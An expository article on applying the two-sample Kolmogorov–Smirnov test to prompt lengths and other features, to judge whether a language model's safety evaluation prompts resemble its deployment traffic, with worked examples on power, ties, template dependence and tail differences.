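# Two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for checking whether evaluation prompts match deployment traffic

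## Evaluation prompts, deployment traffic and what it means for them to match

Developers and auditors test a large language model on a collection of prompts before its release, and they would like to use the results to predict how the model will behave once the public has it. They can safely do so only if the test prompts resemble the prompts that users will send. A quick way to look for a mismatch is to compare some measurable property of the prompts, such as their length, with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test judges whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, and it assumes very little about the shape of the data.

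NAAIMES is a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. In a safety evaluation, the tasks relate to harm. Each task is given to the model as a prompt, and a person or another model grades the response. NAAIMES distinguishes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, from red-team testing, where testers attack a system to find its weak points. A failure rate, the share of prompts on which a model does something it should not, measures propensity.

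Deployment traffic, the other half of the comparison, consists of the inputs that a released model receives from its users within a stated product and period. NAAIMES and statisticians generally use the term external validity for whether test results carry over to this traffic. External validity depends only partly on the prompts, since tools and the style of interaction can differ too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

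A little notation shows why the prompts matter so much. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ among evaluation prompts, $P(x)$ its probability in deployment traffic, and $h(x)$ the probability that the model fails on it. The two failure rates are

$$r_Q=\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x), \qquad r_P=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x).$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution, the rates are equal whatever $h$ is, and the evaluator need not know which prompts cause failures. If $P$ and $Q$ differ, the arithmetic alone implies no relation between the rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about evaluations that find no failures. Zero failures on 520 independent evaluation prompts put a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on $r_Q$ but do not bound $r_P$. Suppose a model fails on every prompt of one kind, which makes up one in 10,000 of the prompts a test-writer would produce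 but one in five of those that users send. An evaluation of 520 prompts would then find no failures about 95% of the time, while the model would fail on one in five user prompts.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed list of questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. An ordinary confidence interval can account for the uncertainty in generalizing from the list to that universe. But questions similar to the benchmark's are still not the questions users ask, and widening the interval doesn't correct for the difference. A matching test is an attempt to check the further generalization from the universe behind the evaluation to deployment traffic.

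### Representative of a stated population

Deployment traffic has no single distribution for evaluation prompts to match. People who chat with a model in a browser send different prompts from programmers who call the same model from their own software, and the users of one product change between August and March. So a claim that evaluation prompts are representative needs to specify the product, the months, the users and what was left out.

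In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI models awaiting release to replay real ChatGPT conversations. The conversations took place between August 2025 and March 2026, and came from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, employees, the enterprise product, the programming interface, the coding tool Codex and every conversation with an attached file. Their estimates best describe the remaining conversations, which they call a "filtered slice of production traffic", so a bank whose staff mostly upload documents could learn rather little from them.

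The statement should also specify whether the unit being sampled is a turn or a conversation. For their main forecasts, Williams and colleagues draw user turns uniformly, so a conversation with forty eligible turns has forty chances of entering the sample. For a public dataset, they draw conversations at random and regenerate only the last response in each. Applied to the same month of traffic, the two procedures would sample different populations, and long conversations would carry far more weight in the first.

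The public dataset WildChat shows how much real prompts vary within a single service. It holds about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access to OpenAI's models. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided its English prompts by time, user group and place. They compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and is near 1 for collections that are alike. Random subsets scored 0.96 on average. Different user groups scored 0.61, different periods 0.54, and different places only 0.05. Seegmiller and Preum meant to keep only English prompts, but one of the Paris prompts they print is in French, so language may account for part of the gap between places. They also read 30 pairs of prompts by hand for each kind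 of comparison and found that later prompts tended to be longer and more elaborate. Ninety pairs is a small sample, but the finding suggests that an evaluation suite that matched the prompt lengths of one spring's traffic could be out of date by the next.

Evaluation prompts may not be a sample from any particular population. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, found that 27.0% of them used convenience sampling, meaning they reused material that already existed for some other purpose. Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. Someone who writes test prompts by hand has no list to sample from, so the "population" is an idealised one, consisting of all the prompts that person would write if they continued in the same way.

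### Estimating frequency and stress-testing

Whether evaluation prompts should resemble traffic depends on what the evaluation is for. It may be meant to estimate how often a failure will occur in use, or to find out how the model responds under stress, in situations that users will almost never create but that would matter a great deal if they did. Williams and colleagues observe that developers generally use the same evaluations for both purposes, which partly explains why people misread the results.

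Estimating how often a failure occurs requires many representative prompts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They calculate that a failure with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. With 500 prompts, the corresponding rate is about 0.6%, which is 200 times higher. Even a perfectly representative suite of 500 prompts will usually miss a failure that occurs on one user prompt in 10,000.

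No feasible random sample is large enough to reliably include the rarest failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million would have about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI therefore still considers adversarial evaluations and red-teaming necessary. A stress test can find rare failures with fewer prompts by concentrating on those likely to cause trouble, but its failure rate no longer estimates how often failures occur in deployment.

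OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation set of conversations representative of challenging examples from production data. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and the card warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Real users may have written these prompts, but the set doesn't resemble ordinary traffic because OpenAI selected for difficult cases.

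A good stress test should therefore fail a matching test against ordinary traffic. If it passes, then probably either the sample is too small to reveal the difference or the chosen property has little to do with what makes the prompts hard. Failing is not a defect, as long as nobody uses the model's failure rate on the stress test to forecast its failure rate in deployment. Prompts that fail the matching test may still be realistic in some respects. Kaur points out that deployment traffic includes deliberate attacks, so an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use but closely resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would let anyone check this.

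### Turning prompts into numbers

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares numbers, so the evaluator has to reduce each prompt to a single number. Any number computed from a prompt is a feature, and it captures one aspect of the prompt and discards the rest. For example, Seegmiller and Preum reproduce a real WildChat prompt, "Make up sentences with this word: impartial", which is seven words long. The invented prompt "Write an insult for my neighbour's son" is also seven words long, so word count can't distinguish the two. A toxicity score, which is a classifier's rating of how abusive a text appears, might well distinguish them.

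Seegmiller and Preum mention complexity, toxicity and topic among the properties that earlier researchers tracked. Topic is a category with no natural order, so this test would need a number in its place, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt concerns medicine. Seegmiller and Preum themselves use perplexity and embeddings. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so strange requests score higher than routine ones. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The small embedding model that Kaur used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers for each prompt. Each number is a feature, just as length is, though it rarely has a meaning that can be put into words. Together the numbers capture far more of the content, but testing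 all of them requires 384 tests.

Comparisons usually start with prompt length. It is easy to compute and defined for every prompt, and a company can disclose a list of lengths without revealing what its users wrote.

### The running example and the vocabulary of testing

Suppose an auditor has 500 evaluation prompts and wants to know whether they match one chat product's traffic in one month. The company supplies the lengths, in words, of 100,000 user prompts drawn at random from that month. These sizes are realistic. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of adversarial prompts, contain 520 and 400 prompts respectively, and Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample has about 100,000.

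The 500 lengths and the 100,000 lengths are samples from two populations: all the prompts that the evaluation's writers might have produced, and all the prompts that users sent to the product that month. The auditor wants to use the samples to draw a conclusion about the populations. The standard theory assumes that each sample consists of independent draws, which is doubtful for evaluation prompts because writers often produce them in families from a common template. Kaur calculates the effect on estimates of a failure rate. If each family has ten prompts and the outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the information falls by a factor of 1.9, so 500 prompts would be worth about 263 independent ones.

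The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that prompt lengths have the same distribution in both populations. The test measures the distance between the two samples and converts it into a p-value, which is the probability of a distance at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. Before looking at the data, the auditor chooses a significance level, conventionally 0.05. If the p-value is at or below that level, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the populations differ. Otherwise, the result is a non-rejection.

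The test can give a false alarm, rejecting when the populations are the same, or a miss, failing to reject when they differ. The significance level caps the probability of a false alarm, here at 5%. It puts no useful cap on the probability of a miss, which depends on the size of the difference and the amount of data. Statisticians usually report the complement of that probability, called power, which is the probability that the test rejects when a given difference exists.

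Power can be much lower than people expect. Kaur simulated a comparison between two models, one failing on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model and a significance level of 0.05, the power was 22.6%. An evaluator who treated every non-significant result as proof that the models were equally safe would be wrong in more than three runs out of four, and would need about 3,700 prompts per model to reach 80% power. That comparison concerns failure rates and uses a different test, so the figures do not transfer to prompt lengths, but the same reasoning applies. The conventional set-up limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, whereas an auditor who wants to rely on a match has more to fear from missing a real difference.

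Suppose the auditor's test on the 500 and the 100,000 lengths returns a p-value of 0.30. This means that if prompt lengths had the same distribution in both populations, samples of these sizes would be at least this far apart 30% of the time. At the 0.05 level, the auditor therefore cannot reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same. The result does not mean that they have a 30% or 70% chance of being the same, because the calculation assumes that they are. Nor does it show that the difference is small. To argue that, the auditor would have to specify in advance the largest difference that counts as small, called an equivalence margin, which the ordinary test does not include.

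## How the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works

The auditor in the running example has two lists of prompt lengths, 500 from the evaluation and 100,000 from deployment traffic. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, turns each list into a curve and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

The curve is the sample's empirical distribution function. For each value $x$, it gives the share of the sample that is at or below $x$. Write $F_n$ for the curve of the $n$ evaluation lengths and $G_m$ for the curve of the $m$ traffic lengths. The KS statistic is

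$$D=\sup_x\,|F_n(x)-G_m(x)|,$$

where "sup" means the largest value as $x$ runs over all possible lengths. Both curves start at 0, to the left of the shortest prompt, and climb in steps to 1. They change only at lengths that occur in the data, so those are the only places where anyone has to check the gap. If $D$ is 0.10 and the gap is widest at 40 words, then the share of prompts with 40 words or fewer differs by ten percentage points between the two samples. The same gap between the two underlying populations is the KS distance, which $D$ estimates.

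Andrey Kolmogorov published a test in 1933 that compares one sample with a distribution specified in advance. Nikolai Smirnov proposed the two-sample version in 1939. Hodges explains in *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test* that as one of the samples grows without limit, its curve converges to the curve of its population, and Smirnov's statistic becomes Kolmogorov's. With 100,000 traffic lengths, the running example is close to that limit.

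Hodges attributes the test's appeal partly to two mathematical properties. The p-value does not depend on the shape of the data, and with enough data the test will detect any difference between the two distributions. In Hodges's view, this generality also gives the test low power against specific differences, such as a shift between the two samples.

### An example by hand

Suppose five evaluation prompts are 12, 15, 20, 40 and 90 words long, and five traffic prompts are 18, 35, 60, 120 and 200 words long. To find $D$, we sort all ten lengths together and update the two shares at each one.

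| Length | Sample | Evaluation share | Traffic share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | evaluation | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 15 | evaluation | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 18 | traffic | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | evaluation | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 35 | traffic | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40 | evaluation | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60 | traffic | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90 | evaluation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 120 | traffic | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
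| 200 | traffic | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The largest gap between the curves is 0.4, so $D=0.4$. The evaluation curve is never below the traffic curve, so the evaluation prompts tend to be shorter. They average 35 words, compared with 87 for the traffic prompts.

The p-value depends on how often a gap of 0.4 or more would arise by chance. With E for an evaluation prompt and T for a traffic prompt, the ten prompts read EETETETETT from shortest to longest. If both samples come from the same population, all $\binom{10}{5}=252$ arrangements of five Es and five Ts are equally likely because, as Hodges explains, one could just as well have drawn all ten prompts first and then picked five at random to call the first sample.

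The arrangements with $D$ below 0.4 are the easiest to count. Reading from left to right, each letter changes the gap between the two samples' cumulative proportions by 0.2, so $D$ stays below 0.4 only if the running counts of E and T never differ by more than one. The ten letters must then form five consecutive pairs, each ET or TE, which gives $2^5=32$ arrangements. The other 220 have a $D$ of at least 0.4, so the exact p-value is 220/252, or 0.87.

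Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequalities for the two-sample case*, reproduce a general formula for samples of equal size, which Gnedenko and Korolyuk published in the early 1950s. If each sample has $n$ observations and $D=k/n$, then

$$p=\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor n/k\rfloor}(-1)^{i-1}\binom{2n}{n+ik}.$$

For $n=5$ and $k=2$ this is $2(120-10)/252$, which again equals 220/252. The terms have a simple interpretation. In 120 arrangements E gets two ahead at some point, and in 120 T does. Both happen in 20 arrangements, which the sum of 240 counts twice. The same formula gives the p-value for every possible value of $D$:

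| $D$ | Arrangements with a gap at least this large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 252 | 1.000 |
| 0.4 | 220 | 0.873 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 0.357 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.008 |

With five prompts a side, the test can therefore reject at the 5% level only if every prompt in one sample is longer than every prompt in the other. Even $D=0.8$ is not enough. An auditor who treated non-rejection as a match would accept almost any pair of samples this small. The 0.87 is also not the probability that the populations are the same. *Are Two Distributions Different From Each Other?*, University of Maryland lecture notes for astronomers, misinterprets a p-value of 0.521 in this way.

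$D$ can take only certain values, so the real false-alarm rate is often lower than the significance level. At a nominal level of 5%, the real rate is 0.8% with five prompts in each sample. With 20 observations in each sample, MIT's *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon tests* (2015) gives a real rate of 3.35%, because the next possible p-value is 8.11%. Removing one observation from one sample lets $D$ take many more values, which makes a test with a false-alarm rate of 5.03% possible.

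For samples of unequal size, Hodges counts paths on a grid. A path starts in the bottom left corner and steps right for each observation from the first sample and up for each from the second. Its greatest distance from the diagonal is proportional to the largest gap between the curves, so the p-value is the share of all paths that get at least as far from the diagonal as the observed one. A computer can count the paths that stay closer by working through the grid and adding, at each point within that distance, the counts for the points to its left and below.

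### Why the shape of the data drops out

The p-value in the example depends only on the order of the ten lengths. $D$ and the p-value would be the same if the longest traffic prompt had 20,000 words instead of 200, or if the auditor replaced every length with its logarithm or applied any other transformation that preserves the order. This is convenient for prompts because one month's traffic may include both one-line questions and whole pasted documents, and the auditor doesn't need a formula for such a lopsided distribution.

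Another way to see this is to replace each length with its percentile in the population. This preserves the order of the lengths, so $D$ doesn't change. If the feature is continuous, with no repeated values, the percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the population looks like. Under the null hypothesis, $D$ therefore behaves as if both samples were drawn uniformly from that range. A proof from MIT uses the reverse argument, generating each sample from uniform random numbers.

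The choice of feature still matters. Counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, can give a different value of $D$ from counting words, because the two counts do not always put prompts in the same order. For example, a prompt full of computer code can have few words and many tokens. The result applies only when the populations are the same. If they differ, the behaviour of $D$, and therefore the power of the test, depends on where and how they differ.

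### The threshold for large samples

For large samples there is a limiting formula, which Smirnov proved in his original papers. First rescale the statistic:

$$M=D\sqrt{\frac{nm}{n+m}}.$$

As both samples grow, the p-value approaches

$$p\approx 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{j-1}e^{-2j^2M^2}=2e^{-2M^2}-2e^{-8M^2}+\dots$$

The formula comes from treating the gap between the curves as a random walk. Under the null hypothesis, the gap starts at zero, moves up or down at each observation, and returns to zero after the last one. In large samples, the rescaled walk approaches a continuous random curve called a Brownian bridge. The series gives the probability that this curve gets at least $M$ away from zero.

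At the significance levels people normally use, only the first term matters. Wei and Dudley calculate that when the first term is 0.05, the full series is 0.04999922. Setting $2e^{-2M^2}$ equal to 0.05 gives $M=1.358$, so the auditor rejects at the 5% level when

$$D>1.358\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

With 500 evaluation lengths and 100,000 traffic lengths, the square root is 0.0448 and the threshold is 0.061. The auditor rejects if the share of prompts up to some length differs between the evaluation and the traffic by more than about six percentage points, or about 30 of the 500 evaluation prompts. The p-value of 0.30 in the running example corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.044, or 22 prompts. A gap of that size would not be unusual if the populations were identical, since half of all such pairs of samples would have a $D$ above 0.037.

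The limiting formula can be inaccurate for small samples. Hodges compared it with exact p-values between 0.002 and 0.05. With 12 observations in each sample, the errors were at most 23%. With 13 in one sample and 12 in the other, they ranged from 38% to 180%, so more data do not always improve the approximation. Wei and Dudley found smaller errors for unequal samples of between 101 and 200 observations. When the formula gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, it was always at least 5% higher than the exact one. A p-value of 0.050 from the formula therefore meant an exact p-value of 0.048 or lower.

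The formula is much better for samples like the auditor's. With so much traffic data, the problem is nearly a one-sample test with 500 observations, and a correction that MIT fitted to tables for that test would lower the threshold by only 0.0003. Massart also proved a bound in 1990 that does not rely on a limit. For any population and sample size, the chance that a sample's curve differs from its population's curve by more than $M/\sqrt{n}$ at any point is at most $2e^{-2M^2}$. For 500 prompts, the chance of a difference greater than 0.061 is therefore at most 5%.

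The quantity under the square root in the threshold equals $1/n+1/m$, so it depends mostly on the smaller sample. With 500 evaluation prompts and 500 traffic prompts, the threshold would be 0.086. Increasing the traffic sample to 5,000 lowers it to 0.064, and increasing it to 100,000 lowers it only to 0.061. Even if the company disclosed the length of every prompt it had ever received, the threshold would still be 0.061 to three decimal places. To halve it, the auditor would need about 2,000 evaluation prompts. A report that cites a comparison with 100,000 user prompts may therefore sound more precise than it is, because the test's resolution depends almost entirely on the 500 evaluation prompts.

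### Repeated lengths

The calculations so far assume that no two observations are equal. Prompt lengths in words are whole numbers, so a sample of 100,000 will contain thousands of ties. Many other features take even fewer values, such as the number of questions in a prompt or whether it contains code.

Ties make the standard p-value too large. If the auditor breaks all the ties at random, for example by adding a tiny random fraction to each length, the two samples fall into one of the equally likely orderings, and the standard p-value is correct for the new $D$. The new $D$ is at least as large as the original, because with ties both curves jump over a whole group of equal values at once, skipping any wider gap that breaking the ties could reveal. The original $D$ therefore exceeds any threshold no more often than the standard calculation assumes.

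Ignoring ties can make the p-value much too large. R Core Team's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Tests*, part of the manual for the statistical software R, has an example with the values 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 in one sample and 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 in the other. The largest gap is 3/7, and the exact p-value that takes account of ties is 8/33, or 0.24. Counting orderings as if all twelve values were distinct would give 6/11, or 0.55. In larger samples, a test that ignores ties at the nominal 5% level would have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.7% for a yes-or-no feature that half of all prompts have. The error is smaller for prompt length, which takes many more values. If lengths were spread evenly over 100 values, the false-alarm rate would be roughly 3.6%.

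Statisticians call such a test conservative because it raises fewer false alarms than its significance level implies. But p-values that are too large also make the test less likely to reject when the populations differ, which favors anyone who wants to claim a match.

A permutation test avoids this problem by computing the p-value from the data, ties included. The auditor pools all 100,500 lengths, randomly splits them into groups of 500 and 100,000, and calculates $D$ for the two groups. After, say, 9,999 random splits, the auditor adds the observed $D$ to the list, and the p-value is the share of these 10,000 values that are at least as large as the observed one. If the two samples come from the same population, the actual split is equivalent to another random split, so the p-value is valid however many ties there are.

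Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev (2026), in *Efficient exact calculation of p-values…*, calculate the exact p-value over all possible deals without shuffling, using a version of Hodges's grid. A path that crosses the boundary partway through a group of tied observations isn't counted as crossing if it is back inside by the end of the group. They also prove that in large samples the permutation test has essentially the same critical values as the ordinary test would have if the true distribution, with all its ties, were known. In one of their examples, half of the pooled observations share the lowest value and a fifth share the highest. For $M=1$, the p-value approaches 0.175 as the samples grow, whereas the standard formula gives 0.270.

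An auditor who relies on default settings will probably not get this correction. R computes exact p-values, with or without ties, only when the product of the two sample sizes is below 10,000. In the running example the product is 50 million, so R uses the limiting formula unless the user asks for a simulation. In Python, SciPy's *ks_2samp* attempts an exact calculation when both samples have fewer than 10,000 observations, but its documentation assumes continuous data and cites Hodges's method, which does not allow for ties. Dimitrova and colleagues provide an R function that handles ties by default.

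Ties that come from rounding are handled differently. An example is a continuous toxicity score stored to two decimal places. R Documentation's *KS2sample*, the manual page for the function by Dimitrova and colleagues, recommends calculating the p-value as if there were no ties and treating it as an upper bound. A rejection is still sound, but a non-rejection is less informative because the true p-value may be below 0.05, so unrounded scores are better where available.

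Rounding on only one side is worse, because it can create a gap that has nothing to do with the prompts. Suppose the company rounds its lengths to the nearest ten words and the auditor doesn't. Traffic prompts of six to nine words would all be recorded as ten, so the traffic curve would be too low at nine words. The University of Maryland notes give a similar warning about astronomical observations made with different instruments. Before running the test, the auditor should check that both sides used the same word counter and treated system prompts, quoted text and attachments the same way.

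### Prompts that depend on one another

The standard p-value also assumes independent draws, but prompts written from a common template are not independent. They usually have similar lengths, so a twentieth prompt from the same template adds little information to the first nineteen.

Suppose the 500 evaluation prompts come from 25 templates with 20 variants each. Suppose also that, for any cut-off length, the correlation between two variants of the same template being at or below it is 0.5. The formula behind Kaur's calculation for failure rates applies here too. The variance of each share on the evaluation curve increases by a factor of

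$$1+(20-1)\times 0.5=10.5,$$

and 500 divided by 10.5 is about 48. The suite locates the curve about as precisely as 48 independent prompts would. With 48 independent prompts, the threshold would be close to 0.20. An auditor who enters 500 into the formula will use 0.061 instead and will reject almost every time, even if the writer's templates, taken as a whole population, have exactly the same distribution of lengths as the traffic.

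Much weaker dependence also raises the false-alarm rate. If applied to prompt lengths, the factor of 1.9 from Kaur's example would increase it from 5% to about 28%.

Traffic prompts can also depend on one another, since the same user may send many similar requests. This matters less when the traffic sample is very large. If the 100,000 prompts came from 5,000 users who sent 20 each, with a correlation of 0.5 between prompts from the same user, they would carry about as much information as 9,500 independent prompts. This is still far more than 500, so the false-alarm rate would rise only to about 6%.

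A permutation test solves the problem only if the auditor shuffles whole clusters, such as all the variants of one template. Shuffling individual prompts scatters the variants of each template across both groups, so the shuffled curves vary much less than the curves of real suites do, and the p-value is still too small. Shuffling whole clusters works well when both sides consist of similar clusters, for example when the traffic sample has 20 prompts from each of several thousand users and one user's prompts resemble each other about as much as the variants of one template do.

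Shuffling whole templates does not work when the traffic sample consists of 100,000 unrelated prompts. Nearly every shuffle would then assign single prompts to the evaluation side instead of templates, and the comparison would again ignore the dependence between variants of the same template. A simple alternative is to pick one variant at random from each template and run the ordinary test on those. The 25 remaining prompt lengths are independent if the writer devised the templates independently, but with so few lengths the threshold rises to about 0.27.

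The two samples must also be independent. They are not independent if the evaluation's writers adapted their prompts from the same traffic that the auditor uses for the comparison, or if someone trimmed the suite until its lengths resembled that traffic. The University of Maryland notes warn against a similar mistake in the one-sample test, which is to fit a curve to some data and then test the same data against that curve. Fitting the curve makes the gap smaller, so the usual thresholds no longer apply. A developer who wants to match lengths can use one part of the traffic sample to do so and give the auditor another part for the test, preferably from different users.

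## Which differences the test detects and which it misses

The auditor with 500 evaluation lengths and 100,000 traffic lengths rejects when $D$ exceeds 0.061. The test reliably detects a real difference only if the KS distance between the two populations is clearly larger than that. Underwood and Paillusson (2024) prove in *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* that $D$ converges to the KS distance as the samples grow, whether or not that distance is zero. The test's power therefore depends on how large a KS distance each kind of difference produces, and some differences that matter a great deal to an evaluator produce a very small one.

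### Shifts in location

The KS distance is easiest to calculate for normal distributions. Raw prompt lengths are too skewed to be normal, but their logarithms may be roughly normal, and taking logarithms doesn't change the KS distance. Suppose the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two-thirds of prompts between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median length. If traffic prompts are about 11% longer than evaluation prompts at every percentile, the logarithms shift by 0.1 standard deviations. If they are about 22% longer, the shift is 0.2.

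The gap between two cumulative curves peaks where the density curves, the familiar bells, cross. Two bells of equal width cross halfway between their centres. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal population at or below $z$, a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations gives a KS distance of

$$2\Phi(\delta/2)-1.$$

This is 0.040 for a shift of 0.1 and 0.080 for a shift of 0.2, so the threshold falls between them.

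There is no general formula for the power of the KS test, but, as *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (1965) points out, it is possible to calculate a lower bound. The bound from Massey (1951), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, uses only the point where the populations are furthest apart. $D$ is the largest gap anywhere, so if the two sample curves differ by more than the threshold at that one length, the test rejects. The gap at a single length is simply a difference between two proportions. It is approximately normal, its mean is the population gap $\Delta$, and its standard deviation is at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$, where $N=nm/(n+m)$. With $c$ for the threshold,

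$$\text{power}\ \ge\ \Phi\big(2\sqrt N\,(\Delta-c)\big).$$

In the running example, $N$ is about 498 and the standard deviation about 0.022. A KS distance of 0.040 is 0.94 standard deviations below the threshold, so the power is at least about 0.17. A KS distance of 0.080 is 0.84 standard deviations above it, so the power is at least about 0.80. (When $\Delta$ is below the threshold, the calculation needs the actual standard deviation instead of the maximum, but near the median the two are almost equal.)

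Massey calls this a "poor lower bound", because the sample curves can also cross the threshold at other lengths. For normal data with a known spread, the best test that treats longer and shorter prompts alike compares the two means. Its power, 0.61 for the smaller shift and 0.99 for the larger, is an upper bound for the KS test. If evaluation prompts are systematically about 10% too short, the KS test therefore has between a 17% and a 61% chance of detecting the difference.

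### Differences in spread and shape

Now suppose the two populations have the same centre but one is 1.5 times as spread out. Their bell curves cross twice, at 1.21 standard deviations of the narrower population on either side of the centre. At the lower crossing, 21.0% of the wider population and 11.4% of the narrower one are at or below this point, so the KS distance is 0.097. The gap at the upper crossing is the same size but in the opposite direction.

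The total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, is twice the KS distance here. The difference is largest for values between the two points where the bell curves cross, which make up 77.3% of the narrower population and 57.9% of the wider one, a difference of 0.194. The KS distance considers only events of the form "at or below $x$", so it captures the wider population's excess in one tail at a time. When the populations differ only in location, the curves cross once and the two distances are equal.

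A KS distance of 0.097 is well above the auditor's threshold, and by Massey's bound, the test's power is at least 0.94. With less data, the test can easily miss such a difference. The University of Maryland notes compare 100 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 and 150 draws from one with a standard deviation of 1.2, again a ratio of 1.5. The observed $D$ was 0.103, close to the true distance, but the threshold for samples that small is about 0.175, so the test missed the difference. A test designed to compare the standard deviations of two zero-centred normal populations found the difference in the same data at about four standard errors.

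Distributions can also have the same centre and standard deviation but different shapes. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. If both have a standard deviation of 1, values more than three standard deviations from the centre are about five times as common in the Laplace. The KS distance between them is 0.062, barely at the threshold. This is the gap about half a standard deviation from the centre, and it comes from the sharper peak. At three standard deviations, the gap is only 0.006.

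The test barely detects some differences in shape. *Statistical Description of Data* (2007), a chapter of the programming handbook *Numerical Recipes*, gives the example of a distribution with a narrow "notch" where the probability is zero. A single observation inside the notch would rule that distribution out, but a KS test would need many. Evaluation prompts generated from templates could produce an extreme version of this problem. Suppose there are 25 templates, all variants of a template have the same length, and the 25 lengths fall at the 2nd, 6th, 10th and so on up to the 98th percentile of traffic. The KS distance is then about 0.02, a third of the threshold, although most user prompts have a length that does not appear in the evaluation.

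### Why tails count for little

The gap between the two cumulative distributions can't be large in the tail. If 1% of user prompts are longer than 2,000 words and no evaluation prompts are, the gap at 2,000 words is 0.01.

*Statistical Description of Data* gives a further reason. The test uses the same threshold at every length, even though chance gaps are much smaller in the tails. The variance of the gap at a given length is proportional to $F(1-F)$, where $F$ is the share of the population at or below that length. In the running example, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.022 at the median and 0.0045 at the 99th percentile. The threshold of 0.061 is therefore 2.7 standard deviations at the median but nearly 14 at the 99th percentile.

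Suppose 20 of the auditor's 500 evaluation prompts (4%) are longer than 2,000 words, compared with 1% of traffic. If the prompts matched traffic, the auditor would expect about five, and the probability of 20 or more would be less than one in a million. But the gap at 2,000 words is only 0.03, half of what the KS test requires. An auditor who chose the 2,000-word cut-off in advance and compared the shares above it would easily detect the difference.

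The KS test is also insensitive to how long the longest prompts are. If 1% of users paste in documents of 20,000 words and everyone else's prompts average 60 words, the mean rises from 60 to about 260, but the documents contribute no more than 0.01 to the KS distance. The Wasserstein distance, which *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020) illustrates as the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, would be about 200 words. Unlike the KS distance, it changes when the auditor takes logarithms of the lengths, so the auditor has to decide whether a difference of 100 words matters equally for short and long prompts.

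### Tests that weigh the gap differently

Several other tests start from the same two curves. The Cramér–von Mises test averages the squared gap over all the pooled observations instead of taking the maximum. The Anderson–Darling test also averages squared gaps, but first divides each by $H(1-H)$, where $H$ is the curve of the pooled sample:

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\ \text{mean}\,(F_n-G_m)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{nm}{n+m}\ \text{mean}\,\frac{(F_n-G_m)^2}{H(1-H)}.$$

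The division in the Anderson–Darling test compensates for the smaller chance gaps in the tails, so the same gap counts about 25 times as much at the 99th percentile as at the median. The test has had a two-sample version since the 1950s, contrary to the claim in the Maryland notes that it can't compare two samples.

Kuiper's test adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other. The threshold is higher, at 0.078 in the running example, but differences in spread or shape usually produce gaps in both directions:

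| Difference between the populations | KS distance (threshold 0.061) | Kuiper distance (threshold 0.078) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.1 standard deviations | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Shift of 0.2 standard deviations | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Spread 1.5 times as large | 0.097 | 0.194 |
| Laplace instead of normal | 0.062 | 0.124 |

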